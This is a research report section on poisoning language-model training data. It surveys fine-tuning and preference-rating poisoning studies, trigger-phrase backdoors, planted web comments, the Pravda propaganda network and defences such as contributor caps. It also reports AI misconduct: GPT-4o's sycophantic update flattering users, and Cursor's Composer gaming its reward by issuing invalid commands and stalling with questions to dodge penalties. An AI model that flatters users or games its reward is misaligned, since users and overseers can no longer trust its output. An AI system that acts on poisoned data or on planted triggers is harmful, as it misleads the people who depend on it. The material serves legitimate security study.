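| Souly and colleagues: answers in German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | Over 80% of answers in German |
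| Clarke and colleagues: German from number lists | Qwen3-8B | Bad lists alone, or with 100,000 clean ones | 5,000 | 0% alone, 72% with clean lists |
| Clarke and colleagues: smallest number that works | Qwen3-8B | 100,000 clean lists | 400 or 500 | 0% with 400, 18% with 500 |
| Sun and colleagues: chosen content in poems | 12 open models, 2 to 32 billion | 1,000 clean examples | 10 | 38.8% on average |

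The experiments have different aims and standards of success, so the fourth column doesn't show how many examples an attacker needs. Answering in German is also easy to learn from examples in German, and presumably much harder from lists of numbers.

The models also differed in how many times they were trained on each bad example. Sun and colleagues made six passes through their data, so ten bad examples appeared 60 times in each model's training. Wan and colleagues made ten passes, so 100 bad examples appeared 1,000 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on each example once.

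The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the model, can matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples at the highest rate they tried, 20 bad ones were enough to make it answer in German more than 80% of the time. At the lowest rate, one-sixteenth as high, the same result took 90 bad examples.

The training method made the biggest difference. Sun and colleagues got nearly all their results with LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added numbers. The average success rate in their comparison was 43.1% with LoRA, but only 4.7% when they retrained the whole model. They think the bad examples have more influence when training can change only a small part of the model.

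That explanation may be right, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower when they retrained the whole model. Since a lower rate made poisoning harder for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it may account for some of the gap. Souly and colleagues also poisoned models without LoRA, training every parameter from scratch, and 250 documents were enough. But the comparison suggests that ten bad examples are a greater danger to a small developer who adapts an open model with LoRA than to one who retrains the whole model at a low learning rate.

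## Can the people who rate answers change what a model does?

People who rate answers can change what a model does, sometimes without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and said that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably made the problem worse. Researchers have also changed models on purpose with dishonest ratings, but in most of their strongest results the attacker wrote answers as well as rating them.

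### From a rating to a behaviour

A reward model like InstructGPT's applies what it learned from labelers' comparisons to every new answer it scores, so one comparison can affect training many times.

With DPO, the method that Olmo 3's developers used, the comparisons train the assistant directly. The loss is the same as for a reward model, except that the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is now

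> score = β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

Here π is the assistant in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage, and β is a constant. An answer's score is positive if the assistant is more likely than the copy to write it. Training on a comparison raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's.

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), works with ratings of single answers. It raises the probability of answers that people liked and lowers the probability of answers they disliked.

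Ratings don't matter when a program checks the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that if the reward for a mathematics problem depends only on whether the answer is right, outsiders have no preference labels to falsify. This assumes the developer controls the computers that generate the answers.

### How flipped ratings can escape notice

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons. In 100 of them, one answer recommends an invented brand of oven, Calder, and the other doesn't. Honest raters prefer the answer without the recommendation 80 times out of 100. If the reward model learns this topic separately from everything else, training brings its predictions into line with the ratings, so the gap between the two answers' scores becomes

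> gap = log( share that prefers Calder / share that doesn't )

Now somebody flips 60 of the 80 ratings that went against Calder. The table shows the result, with accuracy measured against honest raters.

| | Honest ratings | After 60 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that favour the Calder answer | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Score gap | −1.39 | +1.39 |
| Accuracy on Calder comparisons | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the other 9,900 | 72% | 72% |
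| Overall accuracy | 72.1% | 71.5% |

The reward model has reversed its preference about Calder, but its overall accuracy has dropped by only 0.6 points. If the developer tested it on 2,000 honest comparisons, chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by about a point, so the drop wouldn't look suspicious. Real reward models don't keep topics so separate, so the flips might also affect other brands, or other comparisons might weaken their effect.

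The next stage can enlarge the effect. In best-of-N training, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the developer trains the assistant on it. If 5% of the assistant's answers mention Calder and it writes 32 per prompt, the chance that at least one mentions Calder is

> 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

A reward model that always ranked answers mentioning Calder highest would therefore pick one for about 81% of the prompts. If only one answer in a thousand mentioned Calder, it would pick one for about 3%. The reward model can only reinforce what the assistant already writes sometimes.

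### When the attacker writes the comparisons

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, saw this pattern in real reward models. They added comparisons in which the preferred answer praised or criticised one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added 2,000 (4.6%) to a public dataset of 44,000 comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and 3,500 (1%) to another of 349,000 that other researchers had derived from votes on Reddit.

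| Dataset | Test of the reward model | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agrees with ordinary comparisons | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Anthropic | Scores the planted answer above the original good one | 22.2% | 87.8% |
| Reddit | Agrees with ordinary comparisons | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Reddit | Scores the planted answer above the original good one | 64.7% | 89.8% |

The researchers then put an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model through three rounds of best-of-32 training. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions increased and reached at least 10% of answers, which happened in 18 of 24 cases. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 praise cases, at least 95% of answers ended up containing the praise, while in five of the criticism cases, no more than 3% contained the criticism. People would soon notice, though, if an assistant mentioned Coca-Cola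 in nearly every answer.

This attacker could do much more than a labeler who picks the better of two answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues had another model write the planted answers and also put some into the demonstrations, so the assistant sometimes mentioned the subject before the reward model had any influence. The attack succeeded whenever the assistant did so in more than 5.3% of answers, which fits the arithmetic for Calder.

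In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of models, 22 in all, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and ran two kinds of attack, both of which used a trigger phrase in the prompt.

The first attack rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of comparisons to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. With the trigger phrase, mentions increased by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9B, and by 81.9 points in the most vulnerable, Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some series and less so in others.

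The second attack swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of comparisons. This is closer to what a dishonest rater could do, since nobody had to write a new answer, but the attacker still had to add the trigger phrase to the prompt. With the trigger phrase, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points and their honesty scores by at most 12. The scores came from another reward model, so errors in that model would affect them.

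Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned comparisons. For Llama-3-8B and the word "Tesla", they fitted the formula

> log *f* = 143.37 *r* − 7.41

where *f* is the share of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the share of comparisons that are poisoned. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. But if we put numbers into the formula, using natural logarithms, Tesla appears in about 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. On these figures, an attacker with 1% of the comparisons would achieve almost nothing. The formula is only a rough guide, since the equivalent one for "Trump" predicts mentions in more than 100% of the same model's answers at a share of 3%.

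In a further test, the trigger was the current year. Fu and colleagues poisoned comparisons marked 2024 or 2025 and left those marked 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B then also gave much less helpful answers for 2026 and 2027, which weren't in the data. It had apparently learned a rule about later years, so a developer who tested only the years in the training data would underestimate the problem.

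Other researchers have used manipulated comparisons to weaken models' safety training.

### When the attacker can only rate

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that a rater who flips labels has less freedom than someone who adds comparisons, because the rater can use only the comparisons already in the dataset. If only five of the developer's comparisons mentioned Calder ovens, the rater would have few relevant labels to flip. The paper also derives conditions under which no choice of a given number of flips can succeed. Adding comparisons can also be difficult, since *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that it may take a large number of them to mislead training.

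Chatbot users are in a different position, because they can also influence the answers through their prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much a dishonest user could exploit this. They arranged prompts so that a model sometimes stated something false and sometimes something true, then rated the false statements up and the true ones down.

In their main experiments, they used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them dishonest. They aimed for three results: false claims about an invented animal, false financial news, and code that skipped a security check. The table shows how often the trained model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

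| Attacker's aim | Choice between two answers | Open-ended request |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Hardly ever |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Hardly ever |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The right-hand column matters more for an assistant because people rarely give it two statements to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked an open question about the animal, the model answered as it would have before training. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them dishonest, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was probably easier to train in because the model could already write it, while the information about the animal was new.

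The number of bad examples seemed to matter more than their share of the data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. With 100 dishonest ratings mixed into 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This is worrying because one person could submit 100 ratings in a day.

The attack's success depended a good deal on the training method. Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to the KTO results, but their DPO figures for the invented animal are only 11% for choices and 5% for open questions. They also assume that the developer trains on all the dishonest ratings, although the attacker's prompts look odd and a filter might remove them. They trained small open models and took the honest ratings from a public dataset, so we can't tell how many dishonest ratings it would take to affect ChatGPT.

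Newer work suggests why a model may choose the planted answer in a test but seldom write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons in DPO training so that a trigger would make models express unprompted hostility to AI. It tested whether the models had learned this by comparing the probabilities of the planted answers and the alternatives. The learned preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote for new prompts. Training on comparisons makes one answer more likely relative to another, but both can remain improbable. For instance, the planted answer might be ten times as likely as the alternative and still come up only once in a thousand attempts.

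An attacker who designs the comparisons can get around some of this. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using poisoned comparisons selected from a larger set of candidates. One aim was to make the models mislead people about whether junk food is healthy. With 2% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and 87% on the 8-billion-parameter version.

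### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

Honest ratings can also do damage. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had worked on memory, added more recent data and introduced an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

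An extra reward can change which answer wins. For example, suppose our baker, who can't afford a new oven, asks whether to buy one. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are invented.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, main reward only | Total, 70% main and 30% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You would run out of money in April" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| "What a great idea, go for it" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

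The main reward is still higher for the honest answer, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome, so training would make the flattering answer more likely.

OpenAI didn't say how much of the problem came from users' ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it said more cautiously that each change may have played a part, that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, and it didn't report doing so. It didn't mention anyone rating answers dishonestly in either account.

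### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations on prepared prompts generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people would tend to pass.

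The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

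OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but it didn't promise to stop training on users' ratings.

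Other developers have had similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in commercial use, reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict those clicks therefore favoured flattery. Users also seldom rated useful clarifying questions but did rate the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. The developers used these predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

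*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how users rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that relying on Claude might distort what a person believes, values or does. Users rated these conversations favourably. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. Still, the researchers warn that training on such feedback could encourage the behaviour.

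### Training on what users do

Some companies train models on the behavior of users who never click a rating button. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the feature handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor uses people's decisions to accept or reject suggestions as training data.

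In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

> 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length, among other things. Cursor says that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

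In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust the model, tests it and releases it if the results are good. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

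The model also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer tried to use a tool, such as a terminal, with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

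Both accounts come from Cursor, and neither discusses users who might deliberately mislead the model. One programmer has very little weight among 400 million requests a day, but that is only partly reassuring if the number of bad examples matters more than their share, as Hillel and colleagues found for one kind of false claim. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a product like Tab.

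### Less time between a rating and an update

Jain says most companies release a new model every few months. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. It moves this quickly because the training method works best on data from the current version of the model, and each update makes the earlier data slightly out of date.

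The speed leaves little time for people to check anything. In two hours, Tab handles about 33 million requests. A company that trains every few months can hold ratings back, look for accounts that behave strangely and remove their data before it affects the model. With a cycle of a few hours, software has to do most of the checking, and some problems will only show up after several updates.

OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise that GPT-4o was flattering users. A company that updates its model every five hours could release nine more versions in that time, and users' ratings of the flawed model's answers would go into them. A short cycle would also let an attacker see within hours whether dishonest ratings were working, and adjust them.

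*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats poisoning through live feedback as a separate threat from poisoning before release. Its example is a travel assistant that uses feedback to learn which flight providers people prefer. A burst of false ratings could make the assistant steer travellers to one airline before anyone looked at the data.

Frequent updates have a safety advantage, because a developer can correct a mistake quickly. Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model is less able to exploit its reward when real people are using it for work, because they react badly if it doesn't help them. That argument is persuasive for a broken command, which a programmer notices at once, but less so for flattery, which users rewarded, or for insecure code that still runs. Cursor's tests before each release can catch faults that somebody has thought to measure.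 OpenAI had tests of that kind too, but its expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, were the ones who sensed that something was wrong.

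## Which contributors could attack a deployed assistant, and has it happened?

Paid contractors, people who contribute to open datasets and intruders at data vendors are best placed to attack an assistant, because they can supply answers as well as prompts. Ordinary users have far less control. None of the best-known incidents, at OpenAI, Scale AI and Mercor, is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a commercial assistant's post-training data. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, seems to have tried to influence chatbots by filling the web with propaganda, but researchers disagree about whether any of it has affected model training.

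### What each contributor controls

Entries marked "inferred" are guesses from how developers and vendors organise the work. The others rest on published accounts.

| Contributor | Controls | How much they can submit | What stands between them and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or chat user | The prompt, and sometimes a rating; the answer only indirectly | 200 prompts for InstructGPT; unknown for current assistants | For InstructGPT, removal of near-duplicates and personal information; for current assistants, automatic filters (inferred) |
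| Rater | The judgement | Answers to about 830 prompts for InstructGPT (inferred from an even split) | A screening test and close supervision, but seldom a second rating |
| Contractor | The prompt, the answer or the rubric, depending on the project | About 320 demonstrations for InstructGPT (inferred from an even split); fewer but longer tasks today (inferred) | Entry tests, reviewers and activity monitoring |
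| Open-dataset contributor | The prompt and the answer | 6,500 records per task in Super-NaturalInstructions, with no stated limit on tasks | Automatic checks and one or two volunteers, who mainly read the instructions |
| Web author | The text of a page or comment, which mostly goes into pretraining | As much as they can publish (inferred) | Web crawlers, text extraction and quality filters |
| Vendor insider or intruder | Possibly prompts, answers, judgements and other workers' instructions (inferred) | Possibly a whole project (inferred) | The customer's own checks on delivery (inferred) |

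The same person can belong in more than one row. InstructGPT's labelers wrote demonstrations and also ranked answers, and a ChatGPT user can type a prompt and then rate the reply.

### What one InstructGPT customer could have done

All 31,144 of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts came from customers, and OpenAI took at most 200 from each. An account at the limit would have supplied

> 200 / 31,144 ≈ 0.64%

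of the prompts at that stage, about 33 times as many as the average customer. Four such accounts would have supplied more than 2%, which was the share of bad examples in the best-known James Bond experiment. If OpenAI applied the limit to organisations rather than users, as the appendix by Ouyang and colleagues suggests, the accounts would have had to belong to four organisations.

But the customer would have supplied only requests. Suppose he wanted InstructGPT to recommend Calder ovens, an invented brand, and typed 200 requests that mentioned them. A labeler or the model would have written the answers, and labelers and the reward model would have done any judging. The customer could get Calder ovens into InstructGPT's training data, but he couldn't decide what it should say about them.

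He might still have had some influence, since an honest labeler asked for a Calder advertisement will write something flattering. This resembles clean-label poisoning, which Wan and colleagues expect to work even if the developer replaces the labels with its own.

Even so, labelers would probably have answered very few of the attacker's requests. The demonstration set contained fewer than two prompts per customer on average, and he couldn't choose which of his prompts were included. Wan and colleagues also concede that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on a small fraction of what users typed, so an attacker's prompts were unlikely to get in.

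### Who had the access that researchers assumed?

In their 2023 experiments, Wan and colleagues assumed that an attacker could insert roughly 50 to 500 examples into a much larger training set. For dirty-label poisoning, they also assumed that the attacker could write both the text and the answer. A labeler could write both, but a Playground customer could write only the text.

If 40 labelers shared the demonstrations evenly, each wrote about 318 of the 12,725, or 2.5%. Most were answers to prompts that labelers made up. OpenAI trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, compared with ten in the James Bond experiment. A dishonest labeler would have had to falsify about 80% of her work to match the experiment's 2% share of bad examples, and somebody would probably have noticed. She could have matched its total of 100 bad examples by falsifying less than a third. Nobody has tested whether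 that many would have been enough to change a model as large as InstructGPT.

People who contribute to open task collections also have this access. However, some of the datasets that Wan and colleagues altered for the James Bond experiment were well known, such as the IMDb and Yelp reviews. A real attacker would have had to change a copy of one of these on its way into the collection, or get a new dataset accepted. The attack that made a model fail at every task worked reliably only when dozens of tasks contained bad examples, so an outsider would have had to get many submissions past the reviewers.

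OpenAI and Anthropic don't name their datasets, so it isn't clear how much open collections matter to the leading commercial assistants, but both companies pay people for data. A contractor who writes reference answers or rubrics has at least as much control over each record as InstructGPT's labelers had, and an intruder with the right passwords might have more.

### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

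Laboratory results probably overstate the danger. Wan and colleagues tested models with at most 11 billion parameters and didn't put the poisoned models through RLHF after instruction tuning. They also used a model similar to their target to choose the poisoned examples. An outsider usually doesn't know which base model a company will use, how many times it will train on each example or what else will be in the data, and the results of poisoning depend heavily on these details. The company might also discard an outsider's example or have a model write a new answer to it. If the example gets into the training data, later training might dilute its effect.

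The argument from size is the weakest of these. Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a political bias through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, they controlled the whole fine-tuning dataset, which an ordinary contributor wouldn't.

Secrecy about the recipe protects a company more, but attackers may not need to choose their examples carefully. When Wan and colleagues picked 100 wrongly labelled examples at random, the models misjudged 83.8% of test texts on sentiment tasks, compared with 69.2% for carefully chosen examples. On toxicity tasks, the random examples were much less effective (37.7% against 70.7%). An attacker interested only in sentiment tasks could therefore manage with less knowledge. Developers of fully open models also publish their data sources and filters, which leaves an attacker little to guess.

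Dilution is harder to assess because it depends on how much training follows the bad data. A false claim on a web page enters during pretraining, before all of post-training. A contractor's bad demonstration enters during post-training, so much less training follows it, and the contractor may be able to submit more for the next model.

Attack success rates on a commercial assistant would probably be lower than figures like 92.8%, but no company has published a test on its own training process, so we don't know how much lower.

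### Planting claims in web comments

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines two of these uncertainties: whether planted text gets into the training data, and how much of its effect survives instruction tuning. The study looks at comment sections, where strangers can add text to websites they don't own.

To avoid harming real sites, the researchers edited archived pages instead of posting anything online. They took the pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the pages through the software that prepared the web data for Olmo 3.

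| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The planted comment is still there after software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |

The chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section, to plant the 250 poisoned documents that worked for Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They also point out that 0.13% of the archive is a larger share than Wikipedia has of Olmo 3's pretraining documents (0.067%).

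The comparison with Wikipedia overstates the threat. It assumes that somebody comments on every page that allows comments, and that no moderator or spam filter removes them. It also counts documents rather than words. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller than their share of the documents. The estimate is also based on one developer's filters, and another company's might let through more or less.

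Graf and colleagues also looked at planting text through automated advertisements, which appear on far more pages than an attacker could reach by hand. This method doesn't work because the advertisements never get into Common Crawl's archive. Browsers load them only after opening the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts.

In the second half of the study, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. Then they instruction-tuned the models on clean data. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points.

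| Model size (parameters) | Planted share of pretraining text | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

At the highest poisoning rate, about 40% of the effect remained after instruction tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the two largest, which supports the argument about dilution. At lower rates the largest model kept a somewhat bigger share, but the remaining effects are very small and each company pair had only 20 test questions, so the differences may be chance.

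It would be risky to assume that the effect vanishes in a commercial assistant, since in earlier experiments cited by the researchers, the effects of poisoned pretraining data survived both fine-tuning and safety training. But even the largest model in this study is tiny by current standards, and the researchers used only chat and safety data for the instruction tuning. They also measured a preference between two prepared answers, and a model can have such a preference without ever writing the planted claim on its own.

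Developers increasingly have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, this rewriting removed attacks that relied on strange-looking text, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived with their meaning intact.

### Has anyone poisoned a commercial assistant?

Several incidents resemble an attack by contributors, but none is a confirmed case. Users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o too flattering, but OpenAI didn't report that anyone had rated dishonestly. The spammers at Scale AI apparently wanted to get paid. Hackers stole data from Mercor, but there were no reports that they tampered with any.

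The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Companies don't publish their post-training data, so outsiders can't search it for planted examples. Testing the finished assistant may not help much either if the attack depends on a trigger phrase. A company that found bad examples might struggle to tell whether the contributor was malicious or careless. It could delete them without telling anyone, and none of the twelve items in California's disclosure law is about tampering.

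The absence of reported attacks is somewhat better evidence against large, obvious attacks than against subtle ones. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days of releasing the update. An attack that made an assistant fail at many ordinary tasks would probably have been noticed in the same way, but one that made it speak a little too warmly of a single company might not.

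Attackers may also have easier options. Chatbots that search the web can repeat what they find within minutes, so someone spreading a false story doesn't have to wait for the next model or get past training filters.

### What the Pravda network was trying to do

Pravda consisted of about 150 websites in early 2025. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own articles. They publish more than three million articles a year in dozens of languages.

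In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that this material was probably flooding the training data of large language models (LLMs). It called the tactic "LLM grooming". Because it found the sites very unpleasant for people to use, the group concluded that their main audience was probably software.

Other evidence points to a wider Russian interest in the idea. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference that varied information has more influence on the training of future AI. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans included reference websites built for AI developers to collect as training data, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at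 Germany. Both are signs of intent from people other than Pravda's known operators, but neither shows whether any model changed.

### Did Pravda get into training data or only search results?

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. The chatbot may find a Pravda page when it searches the web to answer a question, and the company can prevent this by blocking the site. The developer may also have trained the model on Pravda's articles, in which case blocking the site won't remove what the model has learned.

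NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, started much of the argument in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, saying that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

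In their own test, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those used the site to back up the claim. But about a third of the rest presented Pravda as one side among conflicting reports, which could make it look more respectable than it is.

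Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to prompts about specific stories that few other outlets had covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search turns up little reliable information. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

That argument is good evidence against a general takeover of chatbots by Russian propaganda. It is weaker evidence for choosing between the two explanations, because someone who wanted to groom a chatbot might deliberately write about subjects nobody else covers. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian affairs, sees no contradiction between these results and NewsGuard's, since propaganda does best where other information is scarce. Also, when a chatbot cites a page it found through search, the citation is little evidence of how the model was trained.

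*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, provides more direct evidence about training data. It reports that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Pravda's text is therefore available to developers who use the archive. However, it is a tiny part of the archive, whose monthly releases contain about two billion items each, and a developer's filters may remove it.

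DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from those pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. Instead it tried other propaganda, giving the model an article's opening sentence to see whether it would reproduce the rest:

- The model continued a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times.
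- It didn't reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
- It didn't reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media. Those sites load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages, much as it misses automated advertisements.

Propaganda can get into a model's training data, but having thousands of pages in the archive doesn't guarantee it. Even if an assistant has memorised the RT story well enough to reproduce it from its first sentence, it could still tell a user who asks about the story that the claims are false.

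DFRLab goes further than its evidence when it says that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites the attack by Souly and colleagues, which succeeded with 250 documents. But that attack used a trigger phrase that nothing else in the training data contradicted, whereas many web pages contradict Russian claims about Ukraine. The risk is probably greater for obscure stories, where the training data may contain little else on the subject.

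Later figures don't settle the dispute either. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU get at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate is very rough because it combines survey results, population figures and Google search trends, and it doesn't separate the influence of training data from that of web search. The German broadcaster NDR found a more modest effect. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the chatbots NDR tested named Pravda as a source for 2 of 30 questions, although the Pravda network's German site had published over 800,000 articles.

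A better test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with web search switched off, using a model whose training data extends into 2025. If it still repeated stories that only Pravda had published, it would most likely have learned them in training.

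## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can weaken most published attacks, but each of the main defences has gaps. Filters that look for wrong or strange examples can miss well-disguised ones. Changes to training can suppress hidden behaviour, but they usually make ordinary answers somewhat worse. Limits on contributors are cheap and sensible, but they are supported more by reasoning than by experiments.

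### Limiting what one person can add

A cap on the number of examples accepted from each contributor raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. If an attack takes 100 bad examples and the developer accepts at most 10 from each account, the attacker needs 10 accounts. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per InstructGPT customer had this effect, but OpenAI didn't report testing it against sabotage.

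A cap on contributions has to apply to each person as well as each dataset. Wan and colleagues did more damage when they spread their bad examples over many tasks, so a cap on datasets alone could push an attacker to do the same. To enforce a cap per person, the developer has to check identities, which puts off some volunteers and creates personal data that somebody could steal. A tight cap also discards honest work in projects like OpenAssistant, where a few enthusiasts wrote a large share of the messages.

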